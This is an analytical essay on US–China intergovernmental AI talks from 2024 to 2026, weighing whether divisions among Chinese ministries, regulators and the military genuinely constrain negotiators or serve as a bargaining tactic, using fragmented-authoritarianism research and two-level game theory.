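# Is China's divided bureaucracy a real limit in AI talks or a bargaining tactic?

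## The US–China AI talks and who speaks for China in them

The United States and China have held official talks about artificial intelligence since May 2024, and their presidents discussed it at four meetings between November 2024 and November 2026. The two governments have agreed more than once to keep talking, but they have agreed on very little else beyond a few principles, such as human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has publicly promised the other to test an AI model in a particular way before release, to withhold a dangerous one, or to keep AI out of any specific weapon.

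Washington is partly responsible for this. The US government showed little interest in reviving the talks after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and in May 2026 Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a country one is competing against. The way the Chinese state is organised may also be part of the explanation. In Beijing, ministries, regulators, Communist Party bodies and military commands share authority over AI, and none of the ministries or regulators can commit the others. This divided authority, or fragmentation, may be why Chinese negotiators promise so little, but it may also be a convenient excuse.

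### From Geneva to Shenzhen

- Geneva, 14 May 2024. Officials held the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, with the foreign ministry leading for China. It ended with no joint statement, no cooperation project and no new rules, as Geopolitechs noted from the two sides' published summaries.
- Lima, November 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026, according to aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
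- Beijing, 13–15 May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson announced it on 19 May, in a statement that Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried, and gave no agenda.
- New York, 20 September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met to prepare the next summit, and their teams discussed a channel for raising AI concerns, as reported in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).
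- Washington, 23–25 September 2026. During Xi's state visit the two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026. After a meeting beside the Asia-Pacific summit, the Chinese government called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent later described a further understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

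It is unclear whether the round due in November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). However, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way"), in Taiwan's UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks. No public account of a session that day has surfaced. The presidents are next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

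### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a promise specific enough that others could tell whether the party kept it. Most of what the two governments have agreed to does not meet this standard. The Lima language on nuclear weapons states a shared principle but names no system that either side would have to change. The September agreement on a dialogue is only an agreement to keep talking. The incident channel comes closest, but EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it, which incidents would require a warning, or what either side should do after receiving one. Without those details, outsiders could not show that a government had broken its word by staying silent during a serious incident.

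A commitment in this sense can be small, such as a promise to hand over a specific kind of test result by a set date. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. EconoTimes reported that he has also suggested cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

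Most of the public evidence about the talks comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting, and the two sides' versions may differ. After Geneva, both governments used the word "constructive", but the Americans added that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese added that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. After the Washington summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and reported that the two sides had agreed on that term, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, but EconoTimes could not find that subject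 in China's public summary. It is unsafe to assume that both sides accepted a point that only one of them reported.

All the meetings listed above are Track I, meaning official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial and involve experts or former officials. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes the thirteenth round of one such series, in which more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai in November 2025 and discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". Track 1.5 meetings mix official and unofficial participants. One in Beijing in August 2026 brought Chinese government agencies and think tanks together with the Asia Society and other US participants, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*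 (2026). People at unofficial meetings often speak more freely and agree on more, but they cannot bind their governments, so a friendly Track II meeting is weak evidence of what Chinese officials would sign.

### Who does what on AI in Beijing

Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Beijing summit, is the fullest public guide to the Chinese side. He warns that turf battles inside the Chinese system are very hard to see from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The table draws on his account for the civilian bodies and adds the armed forces. The State Council, in the right-hand column, is China's cabinet.

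| Body | Work on AI | Who sits above it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry (MFA) | Leads AI diplomacy; its arms control department coordinates AI matters within the ministry | State Council; Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy across ministries, and leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | State Council |
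| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet; writes and enforces most binding AI rules, including tests before release | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| Science ministry (MOST) | Advises leaders on where the science is going and funds major projects | State Council; Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang |
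| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Handles industrial uses and standards, co-signs the CAC's rules, and supplies technical work for them | State Council |
| Commerce ministry (MOFCOM) | Handles export controls and trade consultations | State Council |
| Ministries of public security and state security | Police the use of AI; gather foreign intelligence and help to test for cyber vulnerabilities | State Council and Party security bodies |
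| Armed forces (PLA) | Develop and use military AI | Central Military Commission (CMC), under Xi |

Several entries in the right-hand column are Party commissions, which are Communist Party bodies of senior leaders that set policy above the ministries. They give political direction and approval but seldom draft the detailed rules. Some have no large staff and rely on a ministry-level body as their office. The CAC fills this role for the cyberspace commission, and MOST fills it for the science commission.

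In China's bureaucracy, a body can give orders to those beneath it in its own chain of command, but not to bodies of equal rank. The ministries in the table, the NDRC and the CAC all hold ministerial rank. Sheehan considers the NDRC and the CAC slightly more important than their peers, but this doesn't entitle them to give the others orders. China's leaders apparently assigned the NDRC a coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared, but that role has never been made formal or public, and Sheehan could not establish how well it works.

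Suppose American negotiators asked to see the results of safety tests on a new Chinese frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An MFA official in the talks could not order anyone to produce them. The CAC runs the testing system, institutes under MIIT do part of the technical work, and the NDRC might object on behalf of an industry it is trying to build up. The official could seek the consent of each, or take the request to someone with authority over all of them. That person would have to be very senior, since the MFA and the CAC answer to different Party commissions. A request about military AI would have to go higher still, because the PLA takes its orders from the CMC and only Xi has authority over both the military and civilian chains of command.

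Who speaks for China has also changed during the talks. The MFA led in Geneva and announced the new dialogue in May 2026, but by September He Lifeng had taken over the lead. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a MOFCOM spokesperson called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, so he outranks any minister. He also ran the NDRC before his promotion, and a protégé of his runs it now. But his field is the economy, and neither the CAC nor the PLA reports to him.

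Sheehan thinks that throughout the system, the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. His clearest example is the CAC, which has a short line to the top leadership but is a domestic, Party-centred organisation that developed around policing online content. As far as he knows, it has little practice in discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

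### Two readings of the same record

If the limit is real, divided authority prevents Chinese negotiators from making commitments that they or their leaders would otherwise make. The officials at the talks would have no power over the bodies that must carry out a promise, and they could not get the necessary consent in time, or at all. A refusal or delay would then result from divisions in the bureaucracy and be weak evidence of what Xi and his colleagues want.

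On the tactical reading, China's leaders use divided authority to avoid commitments they could make, even if the division is real. A negotiator can say that a question belongs to another ministry, or the leadership can send a delegation that is not responsible for the subject the Americans want to discuss, such as frontier models or military uses.

If China's negotiator cannot commit, the Americans need a different counterpart, either an official from the body that would have to act or a leader who can instruct several bodies at once. Sheehan suggests the CAC for talks on testing frontier models and the NDRC for AI policy as a whole, with He Lifeng as the natural counterpart to Bessent. If the obstacle is instead that China's leaders will not commit, Washington needs to change its offer, because a new counterpart would not help.

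Such an offer could require a large concession. Chinese officials in Geneva wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which urges Washington to reject any trade of advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments. If the American government thought China was unwilling to commit when it was actually unable, it might make that trade and receive a promise that China could not carry out. If it made the opposite mistake, it would waste round after round looking for the right ministry while China's leadership had no intention of agreeing.

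Sheehan, however, thinks the most important steps on AI safety will, for now, be those each country takes at home, and that the talks are more useful for passing on warnings and testing methods than for exchanging promises. He also points out that Washington cannot choose whom it meets on its own, because the two governments negotiate over the delegations as well as the agenda, and the Chinese side has its own preferences about which Americans should attend.

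## The case that divided authority really binds Chinese negotiators

A specific promise about AI would usually need work from several Chinese bodies, and any of them could hold it up by not cooperating. If this divided authority is a real limit, it is enough to explain why Chinese delegations arrive with general principles and leave without promising anything specific, even if nobody in Beijing has decided to refuse.

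Suppose that, halfway through a session, American negotiators offered to report serious AI incidents to China within 48 hours if China did the same. The CAC would have to make Chinese companies report such incidents to it quickly. The ministry of public security, which investigates cybercrime, might want to finish its own inquiry before a foreign government heard about the case. The ministry of state security might fear that a report would reveal a weakness American hackers could use, and MIIT might want to shield the companies it supports. Each of these bodies would have to do part of the work, so even without a formal veto, any of them could keep China from fulfilling the promise by acting slowly or not at all.

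The official leading the Chinese delegation would have no power to settle the disagreement. According to Sheehan, the MFA's department for North America led the delegation at Geneva in 2024, which also included members from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The head of one MFA department cannot overrule bodies that rank equal to the whole MFA. Such a delegation can safely present only positions that its members' superiors have already agreed on. If the other side proposes something new, the delegation has to take it home and seek consent again, and the answer may not come until the next meeting, months later.

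Bargains that trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another are even harder to reach. A negotiator with full authority could accept faster incident reports in return for easier access to American chips. In a divided system, the CAC would have little reason to agree, because it would take on the burden while the NDRC and the chip buyers benefited.

A negotiator's win-set is the range of agreements that everyone with a say at home would approve. Adding another body whose consent matters can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. If five bodies each had an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, and decided independently, all five would accept it only about a third of the time. The actual odds would differ because agencies influence one another and a superior can overrule them, but a proposal that most of the government likes can still fail.

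### Fragmented authoritarianism

The theory behind this argument comes from research on Chinese energy policy in the 1980s. In *Policy Making in China* (1990, first published in 1988), Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied the leaders in charge of energy, the state planning bodies, the ministries for petroleum, coal and electric power, and the bodies that controlled finance and foreign trade. Their framework, which became known as fragmented authoritarianism, describes a state whose top leaders are very powerful but whose agencies each hold only part of the authority needed to get something done. According to the essay collection *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism* (2017), David Lampton stressed the bargaining among officials in the same period, while Lieberthal and Oksenberg described the institutions in which they bargained.

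Lieberthal restated the theory in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*. China gives each body a rank and a field of work, so a project that crosses several fields often needs agreement among bodies "where no single body has authority over the others". The economic reforms widened these divisions. Agencies and local governments gained money outside the central budget that they could spend on their own priorities. Leaders also punished officials less often for backing proposals that lost, so officials argued harder for their own side. Large projects therefore came to depend on bargaining, by which Lieberthal meant negotiation over resources among units that can in effect veto one another.

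Lieberthal acknowledged that the evidence was narrow. Foreign scholars had mainly interviewed officials in the economic agencies, one of the six groups of bureaucracies he identified. Some scholars had interviewed systematically up to the level of vice minister, but none had regular access to ministers or anyone above them. The 1992 book's studies of education, personnel management and the armed forces found much less bargaining. Lieberthal concluded that officials bargain when there are tangible resources to divide and when policies leave them some leeway.

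AI meets these conditions only in part. The NDRC oversees plans for computing centres and investment, which involve the kind of resources agencies bargain over. The CAC's policing of online content is closer to propaganda, where scholars found less bargaining or had little access. The theory is therefore a better guide to how the NDRC would respond to a proposed limit on computing power than to how the CAC would respond to a request for test results.

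The theory also leaves China's top leaders with much power. Lieberthal wrote that no institutional rule seriously limited what they could decide as a group. But they depended on the agencies for information and to carry out decisions, and they were obeyed less when they seemed hesitant or divided.

Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, kept this framework but argued that more people had entered the bargaining. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for peripheral officials, journalists and campaigners who put time and reputation into changing a policy, often by changing what people think it is about. He drew on about 80 interviews on dams and 12 on cigarette lighters.

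One of his cases concerns the Nu River in Yunnan, where the provincial government and a state company wanted to build 13 hydropower stations. In August 2003, the NDRC called a meeting that approved the plan in two days. The company then hurried to get the State Council's approval before an environmental assessment law took effect on 1 December. Mou Guangfeng, an official at the environmental protection agency, found the haste suspicious, and he and a group of campaigners rallied scientists and journalists against the plan. The company missed its deadline, and Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project in February 2004. Mou felt isolated and powerless in his own government, yet he had helped to stop a plan the NDRC backed. The case supports the claim that one agency can delay another, although the premier had to step in to suspend the project.

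The lighter case is closer to diplomacy. In 2001, Huang Fajing, a manufacturer in Wenzhou, learned that the European Union was planning child-safety rules for lighters worth less than two euros. Chinese officials told him that lighters weren't important enough for them to help. He presented the rules to journalists as another foreign attempt to hold China back, and a new bureau in the commerce ministry, which was looking for a first case, took up the cause. Huang joined several Chinese delegations to Europe, and in 2006 the EU adopted a decision that distinguished lighters by technical features instead of price, which the Chinese side considered a victory. In this case, a small bureau with its own interests added a demand to China's position. The constraint reading needs stronger evidence, of an agency preventing negotiators from making a promise they wanted to make.

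In a paper on why China makes some energy decisions faster than others, Bo Kong found that speed depends partly on how strong and united the opponents with a veto are, and partly on whether the central leadership has clear preferences. He considers the decision-making process increasingly consultative, but also increasingly prone to deadlock.

### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI...* (2026) applies this argument most directly to the AI talks. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know most about testing advanced models often lack the authority to regulate them, and the officials who have that authority lack the skills to evaluate the models.

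China has capable technical bodies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025 with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The same year, a national standards committee and a cybersecurity centre, working under the CAC's guidance, issued a broader framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But these bodies may have no authority to decide what counts as a threat to national security, and they do not appear to have the links with the police ministry needed to test models under classified conditions.

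The MFA has the opposite problem. It has a seat at the talks, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the public security ministry or the PLA. It relies heavily on technical advice from outside experts, including an institute at Tsinghua University led by Xue Lan. If the Americans proposed a method of testing models, an MFA negotiator would need outsiders to judge whether it was sound and other ministries to carry it out. This fits Sheehan's view that the Chinese officials best placed to meet Americans seldom hold much power.

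Moving the talks into the trade channel in September 2026 solved only part of the problem. MOFCOM can use export controls as leverage, but Asia Society notes that the NDRC can still step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security. He Lifeng, who now leads for China, outranks the ministers but not everyone whose help he might need. Cai Qi, who oversees the CAC, and Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, outrank him because they sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, and he does not. Zhang Guoqing, who oversees MIIT, is a vice premier like him. To promise test results, He Lifeng might need the agreement of all three.

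Asia Society's evidence for this mostly describes who is responsible for what. It shows that a promise would need many people's consent, but it doesn't identify a promise that failed because one of them withheld it. Asia Society blames the collapse of the Geneva channel mainly on staffing it with generalists who lacked technical knowledge and authority, but the effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of the change of president in Washington. It also calls its causal claim "deliberately bounded", accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and finds a similar gap on the American side.

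A footnote in Sheehan's guide contains better evidence that division has affected an outcome on AI. The United States was due to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China did not want to be left out, but foreign contacts told Chinese experts that it would need its own institute even to be considered. Influential Chinese experts pressed the government to create one. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed through the late summer and autumn over who would own it. The government settled on an association of existing organisations (CnAISDA) and launched it in Paris in February 2025, three months after the meeting. Asia Society adds that the association does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

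In this case China had a reason to act and a deadline, yet it produced a weaker body, too late for the meeting. We would expect this if agencies were obstructing something the government wanted. But Sheehan's account relies on what people told him. China's leaders may also have preferred a loose association because it would give foreigners less to inspect. And an institute might not have won China an invitation anyway.

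Much of the rest of Sheehan's map can support either side. He has heard, but could not confirm, that a vice-chair of the NDRC leads a government-wide working group on AI. If the NDRC's coordinating role is weak, that helps explain why nobody below the top can assemble a Chinese offer. But the leadership has reassigned powers when it wanted to. In 2023 it created a data agency under the NDRC and took some authority over data away from the CAC. The CAC could not prevent the change, though the new agency's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a compromise.

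### What Chinese analysts say

In 2020 Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, urged world leaders to engage Xi directly on nuclear arms control, arguing that even a symbolic endorsement from him would help start a much-needed discussion inside China. This implies that officials below Xi were unlikely to start that discussion themselves. The lack of a signal from the top is related to the problem of divided authority, but it is different from a quarrel between ministries.

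Scholars at Chinese institutions gave other reasons for caution when they wrote about the AI talks in May 2026. aisafetychina summarised four of these views:

- Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She blamed the idea of an "AI race" for deepening mistrust and proposed narrow exchanges on subjects such as safety testing.
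- Sun Chenghao, at the same centre, wanted to turn the Lima principle on nuclear weapons into detailed rules and to bring in other nuclear powers. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.
- Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, insisted on reciprocity and said China would not accept systems of risk assessment that the United States had defined alone.
- An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an established foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards an effective system for governing AI.

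None of the four, as summarised, blamed divisions among Chinese agencies. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) traced the two-year standstill to the start of the second Trump administration. It also predicted friction over the countries' different approaches to governing AI and described chip sales as the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity.

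These views count slightly against the claim that divided authority really binds Chinese negotiators. Cai, in particular, objects to the terms of a possible agreement, and that objection would still apply if China's agencies worked together perfectly. But scholars at Chinese universities and official think tanks have good reasons not to tell foreign readers that their government struggles to coordinate itself, so their public essays are a poor place to look for complaints about the bureaucracy.

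### Has Xi's centralisation ended fragmentation?

Xi Jinping has concentrated power in himself and in Party bodies since he became leader in 2012, so it may seem odd that ministries could still delay decisions. His chief of staff oversees the CAC, and a Party commission revived in 2023 directs science policy. Xi could presumably order a commitment on AI if he wanted one.

One reply is that a stronger leader does not by himself remove the divisions below him. Lieberthal's theory always placed the fragmentation below the top, and the ministries still hold equal rank. Grünberg's *The Party-state Order* (2018) concluded that much of the theory still described China's energy administration after several reorganisations. In January 2010 the government announced a National Energy Commission to coordinate energy policy, with the premier as chair and 21 members, mostly of ministerial rank. Grünberg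 could find no visible output from it, and judged that it had become an empty shell because established agencies would not share or give up their authority. An earlier commission with the same name, created in 1980, lasted only two years, and an energy ministry set up in 1988 never gained real control of the sector.

So putting a senior person in charge does not guarantee that agencies will cooperate, which is a reason for caution about what He Lifeng can deliver. But the 2010 commission began before Xi came to power, and Grünberg wrote his essay in 2014 and early 2015, before much of Xi's reorganisation. Grünberg also found that leading small groups (committees of top officials) could force decisions when formal bodies failed. Xi could use such a group for AI, but according to Asia Society he has instead divided responsibility for it among several senior leaders, which would make the fragmentation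 partly his own choice.

Another reply is that Xi and his closest colleagues have too little time. When more decisions go to the top, more of them have to wait. Oil & Gas Journal's *State companies hold power over Chinese energy policy* describes this problem in an energy leading group before Xi's time. Its members were powerful enough to intervene when problems arose, but their main jobs kept them from dealing routinely with conflicts between agencies. The group issued guiding principles and left the concrete policies to others.

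The same thing plausibly happens under Xi, but this is an inference from an older case in another field. It also fits AI imperfectly, because Xi has clearly found time to consider AI in general. He has discussed the subject with American presidents at four meetings, and he personally promoted a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in November 2025, according to Asia Society. Overload could still explain why nobody has settled the details of a promise, such as which test results to share and with whom.

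Officials may also be afraid to act without instructions. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* describes this fear among senior officers after Xi's purges, which were especially severe in the force that operates most of China's nuclear arsenal. Generals who fear appearing disloyal have become less willing to support politically risky initiatives such as arms control negotiations. Civilian officials may have become more cautious for the same reason, but the article's evidence concerns generals.

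Like divided authority, fear of this kind would lead a negotiator to read out a prepared position and refuse to discuss anything else. But the cause would be too much power at the top. Coordination among ministries would not help an official who is waiting for Xi's instructions, whereas Xi could solve the problem by telling the official what to offer.

The effect of Xi's word would depend on how specific it was. In Lieberthal and Lampton's book, Melanie Manion studied how officials carried out a retirement policy and found that they tended to treat flexible or ambiguous policies as no policy at all. They were more likely to comply when leaders gave clear instructions and reduced the risks of acting. By that logic, Xi's general support for AI safety would not change what the ministries do very much, but a detailed order probably would.

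A detailed order might be enough for a narrow promise, such as naming the office that answers the incident channel. It would help less with a promise to share the results of safety tests on frontier models. Asia Society thinks China still has no body with clear power to evaluate those models' risks, and even Xi could not create one, staff it with experts and get it working with the AI companies in the few weeks between meetings.

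## The case that it is a convenient way to avoid commitments

A government that did not want to make promises about AI would find a divided bureaucracy very useful. Its officials could attend every meeting and agree to general principles, but whenever the Americans asked for something specific, the people with authority over it would not be at the talks. On the tactical reading, Beijing does roughly this. Anyone who takes this view has to show that China's leaders do not want to make the commitment in question, and that they use the divisions to avoid it.

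The argument gets stronger the longer the talks go on. Xi could not build a testing body in the few weeks between two meetings, but he has had more than two years since Geneva. In that time he could have told the CAC to prepare an offer, or named one official to speak for every agency on AI. China's leaders can reassign powers when they care enough, as they did with data in 2023. If they have left authority over AI divided, they may not mind the result. However, Washington showed little interest in the talks for much of this period, so Xi had little reason to prepare for them.

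Such an excuse would also be hard to disprove. Even Sheehan could not confirm who coordinates AI policy across the government. An American negotiator who was told that the Ministry of State Security objected to a proposal would have almost no way to check.

### Pleading and staffing

Beijing could use its divisions to avoid commitments in two ways. A negotiator could say that he would accept a proposal but other ministries will not agree to it, or the leadership could send negotiators who have no authority to commit. The second way doesn't require anyone to lie. If the Americans in Geneva had asked the head of a Foreign Ministry department for the results of safety tests, he could have replied truthfully that he had no power to provide them.

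No public record has surfaced of a Chinese official citing internal divisions as an excuse in the AI talks. In their statements, officials speak for the country as a whole. A few days after the Washington summit in September 2026, a spokesperson said that China was willing to keep up exchanges through the new dialogue, as reported in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The New York session that month was "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By its own account, the Chinese side complained in Geneva about American restrictions rather than divisions within its own government.

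No account has appeared of Chinese negotiators using their divided bureaucracy as an excuse, but this is only weak evidence that they don't. They would probably do so in private, and published summaries of Track II meetings tend to list topics without attributing remarks. Still, Americans who kept hearing the excuse would have had good reason to mention it, because it would help explain why the talks had produced so little. Until such an account appears, the case that the excuse is a bargaining tactic has to rest on evidence about staffing.

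It is hard for outsiders to tell why China sends the delegates it does. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, while specialists in technology policy led the American one. According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published a few months later, party leaders consider international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts, company bosses or anyone else who does not answer directly to them. They also saw the Geneva meeting as mainly about relations with the United States and only secondarily about AI. With those views, China would send diplomats even if it were not trying to avoid commitments.

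The change of delegation in September 2026 also does not fit well with a staffing tactic. China sent He Lifeng, a member of the Politburo, who would be an unlikely choice if its leaders wanted to avoid commitments by sending officials without power. After hours of talks with him in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The two presidents agreed to an incident channel within the week.

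One can still argue that He Lifeng was a clever choice, because he is senior enough to satisfy the Americans but has no authority over the CAC or the PLA. But China may simply have matched the American team. His counterparts were the Treasury secretary and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, neither of whom commands soldiers or runs a laboratory that tests models.

### Why tied hands can help a negotiator

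The tactical reading draws on bargaining theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". Suppose a buyer can prove that her bank will lend her no more than $300,000 for a house. A seller who would otherwise have held out for $320,000 may accept the lower price because the buyer cannot pay more.

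In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters, he kept seeing negotiators gain leverage by limiting what they could concede. One of his examples was an American administration constrained by law. Foreign governments can read the law, so they know that the president's negotiators cannot go further. He also warned that a negotiator who limits himself too strictly may leave the other side with nothing it can accept, and the talks may then break down.

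Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built this idea into a wider theory of international negotiation as a game at two tables. A negotiator bargains with foreigners at one table and with people at home at the other, and any agreement has to satisfy both. The people at home can be government agencies as well as voters or legislators, and their approval can be as informal as a willingness to carry out the deal. The range of agreements they would approve is called the win-set. A small win-set makes an agreement less likely, but it also improves the negotiator's terms because the other side cannot push as far.

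It follows that a negotiator has a reason to make his win-set look smaller than it is. He usually knows more about politics in his own country than his opponent does, so the claim is at least plausible. Putnam gives several cases of negotiators pointing to limits at home:

- In talks over Trieste in 1954, Italy's weak government warned that it could lose an election unless it got something. The British negotiator later recalled that the Italians played this card two or three times and that it nearly always worked.
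- During the negotiations over the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.
- Before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant to stimulate his economy. He privately favoured doing so, but the finance ministry and the central bank were against it.

Schmidt's case is the most useful here because he pretended to be reluctant while his government really was divided. Most of the American officials involved didn't see what he was doing. However, he was using foreign pressure to get a policy past his opponents at home, and he made a commitment and kept it. The case shows that outsiders can badly misjudge what a foreign leader wants, which is a problem for both readings of China.

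Putnam also saw that a negotiator might disguise unwillingness as inability. He distinguished between a government that breaks a promise by choice and one that breaks it because people at home will not let it comply. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, particularly because the first has a reason to pretend to be the second. Putnam was writing about promises already made, but a government deciding whether to make one faces the same temptation.

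Putnam wrote that a country concerned only with getting better terms might do best to send "a mere clerk" as its chief negotiator. A clerk has few favours to offer people at home and little influence over them, so he can agree to less. Putnam therefore thought diplomats had a practical as well as a symbolic reason to refuse to negotiate with someone of lower rank.

But he doubted that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship like China's could claim as convincingly as a democracy's that domestic pressure rules out a deal. The Yugoslav negotiator in the Trieste talks later made light of the difficulty of selling the agreement to angry Slovenes, since Tito's government could influence public opinion whenever it wanted to. Many Americans would likewise doubt a Chinese official who said the CAC would not allow something, because they would assume Xi could overrule it. An objection from the armed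 forces might be more convincing in some undemocratic states. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. But the PLA answers to a commission that Xi chairs.

Claiming that the bureaucracy ties its hands can also hurt Beijing. If Washington believed that Chinese agencies might block an agreement, it would also worry that they might refuse to carry one out, and it would want more in return for signing. Putnam adds that a negotiator who misrepresents his limits can damage his own side when both sides are looking for new arrangements that would benefit them, because finding these requires fairly accurate information about what each can accept. Much of the possible cooperation on AI is of this kind, such as working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Exaggerating its limits would therefore be a poor tactic for a Chinese government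 that wanted such an arrangement, though it would do no harm to one that didn't.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's work on bargaining depends too much on microeconomics and on a narrow American view of the Cold War, and that it misrepresents two of his main examples, Cuba and Vietnam. This criticism is a reason not to treat his theory as evidence about Beijing. The theory explains why a government might exaggerate its divisions, but showing that China does so requires evidence about China itself.

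### An invented example

Suppose the two governments are negotiating over how strictly each must test its frontier models before release, on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 100 (very demanding tests, with the results open to the other side). Washington wants strict rules and would accept nothing below 40. Beijing prefers looser ones but would accept anything up to 70. They could agree on any figure from 40 to 70, and if they chose the midpoint, they would settle on 55.

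Now suppose the Chinese negotiator says that a powerful ministry will accept no more than 50. The range shrinks to between 40 and 50, and splitting the difference gives 45. Beijing has moved the result 10 points in its favour without offering anything in return.

| Highest figure Beijing says it can accept | Range open to both sides | Result if they split it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 to 70 | 55 |
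| 50 | 40 to 50 | 45 |
| 35 | None | No deal |

The result depends on whether Washington believes the ministry's limit is real, which it may not be. If Washington does not believe this, it can hold out for 55, and Beijing must then decide whether to admit that it could go higher.

Unlike the other rows, the last row shows Beijing claiming a limit, 35, that would put every possible agreement out of reach. A government that wanted a deal on better terms would never do this on purpose, but it would suit a government that wanted no deal and preferred not to say so.

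A government that wants a deal has to be careful about exaggerating its limits, because it may not know Washington's true minimum. If that minimum were 52, a government that falsely claimed it could go no higher than 50 would prevent a deal, even though both sides could have accepted anything from 52 to 70. A government that wants no deal faces no such risk and can exaggerate as much as it likes.

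The numbers are invented, and governments do not always split the difference. Real negotiations also cover several subjects at once, so Washington might, for example, offer access to chips to persuade Beijing to accept stricter tests.

### What Beijing might want to avoid

If Beijing is using its divided bureaucracy as a bargaining tactic, it must have a motive. There are several plausible motives, some of which would lead it to refuse a commitment altogether and others only to hold out for better terms.

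China is behind the United States in frontier AI but believes it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, argued in the autumn of 2026 that this belief makes cooperation harder, as reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The gap is small by some measures. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in a widely used set of ratings, according to Stanford University figures in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). However, Global Times is a Chinese state outlet, and AI has moved quickly since then. A country in this position may fear that common rules would keep it behind. Project Syndicate found that many Chinese experts on AI governance see the American approach as disingenuous, or as an attempt to lock China into second place.

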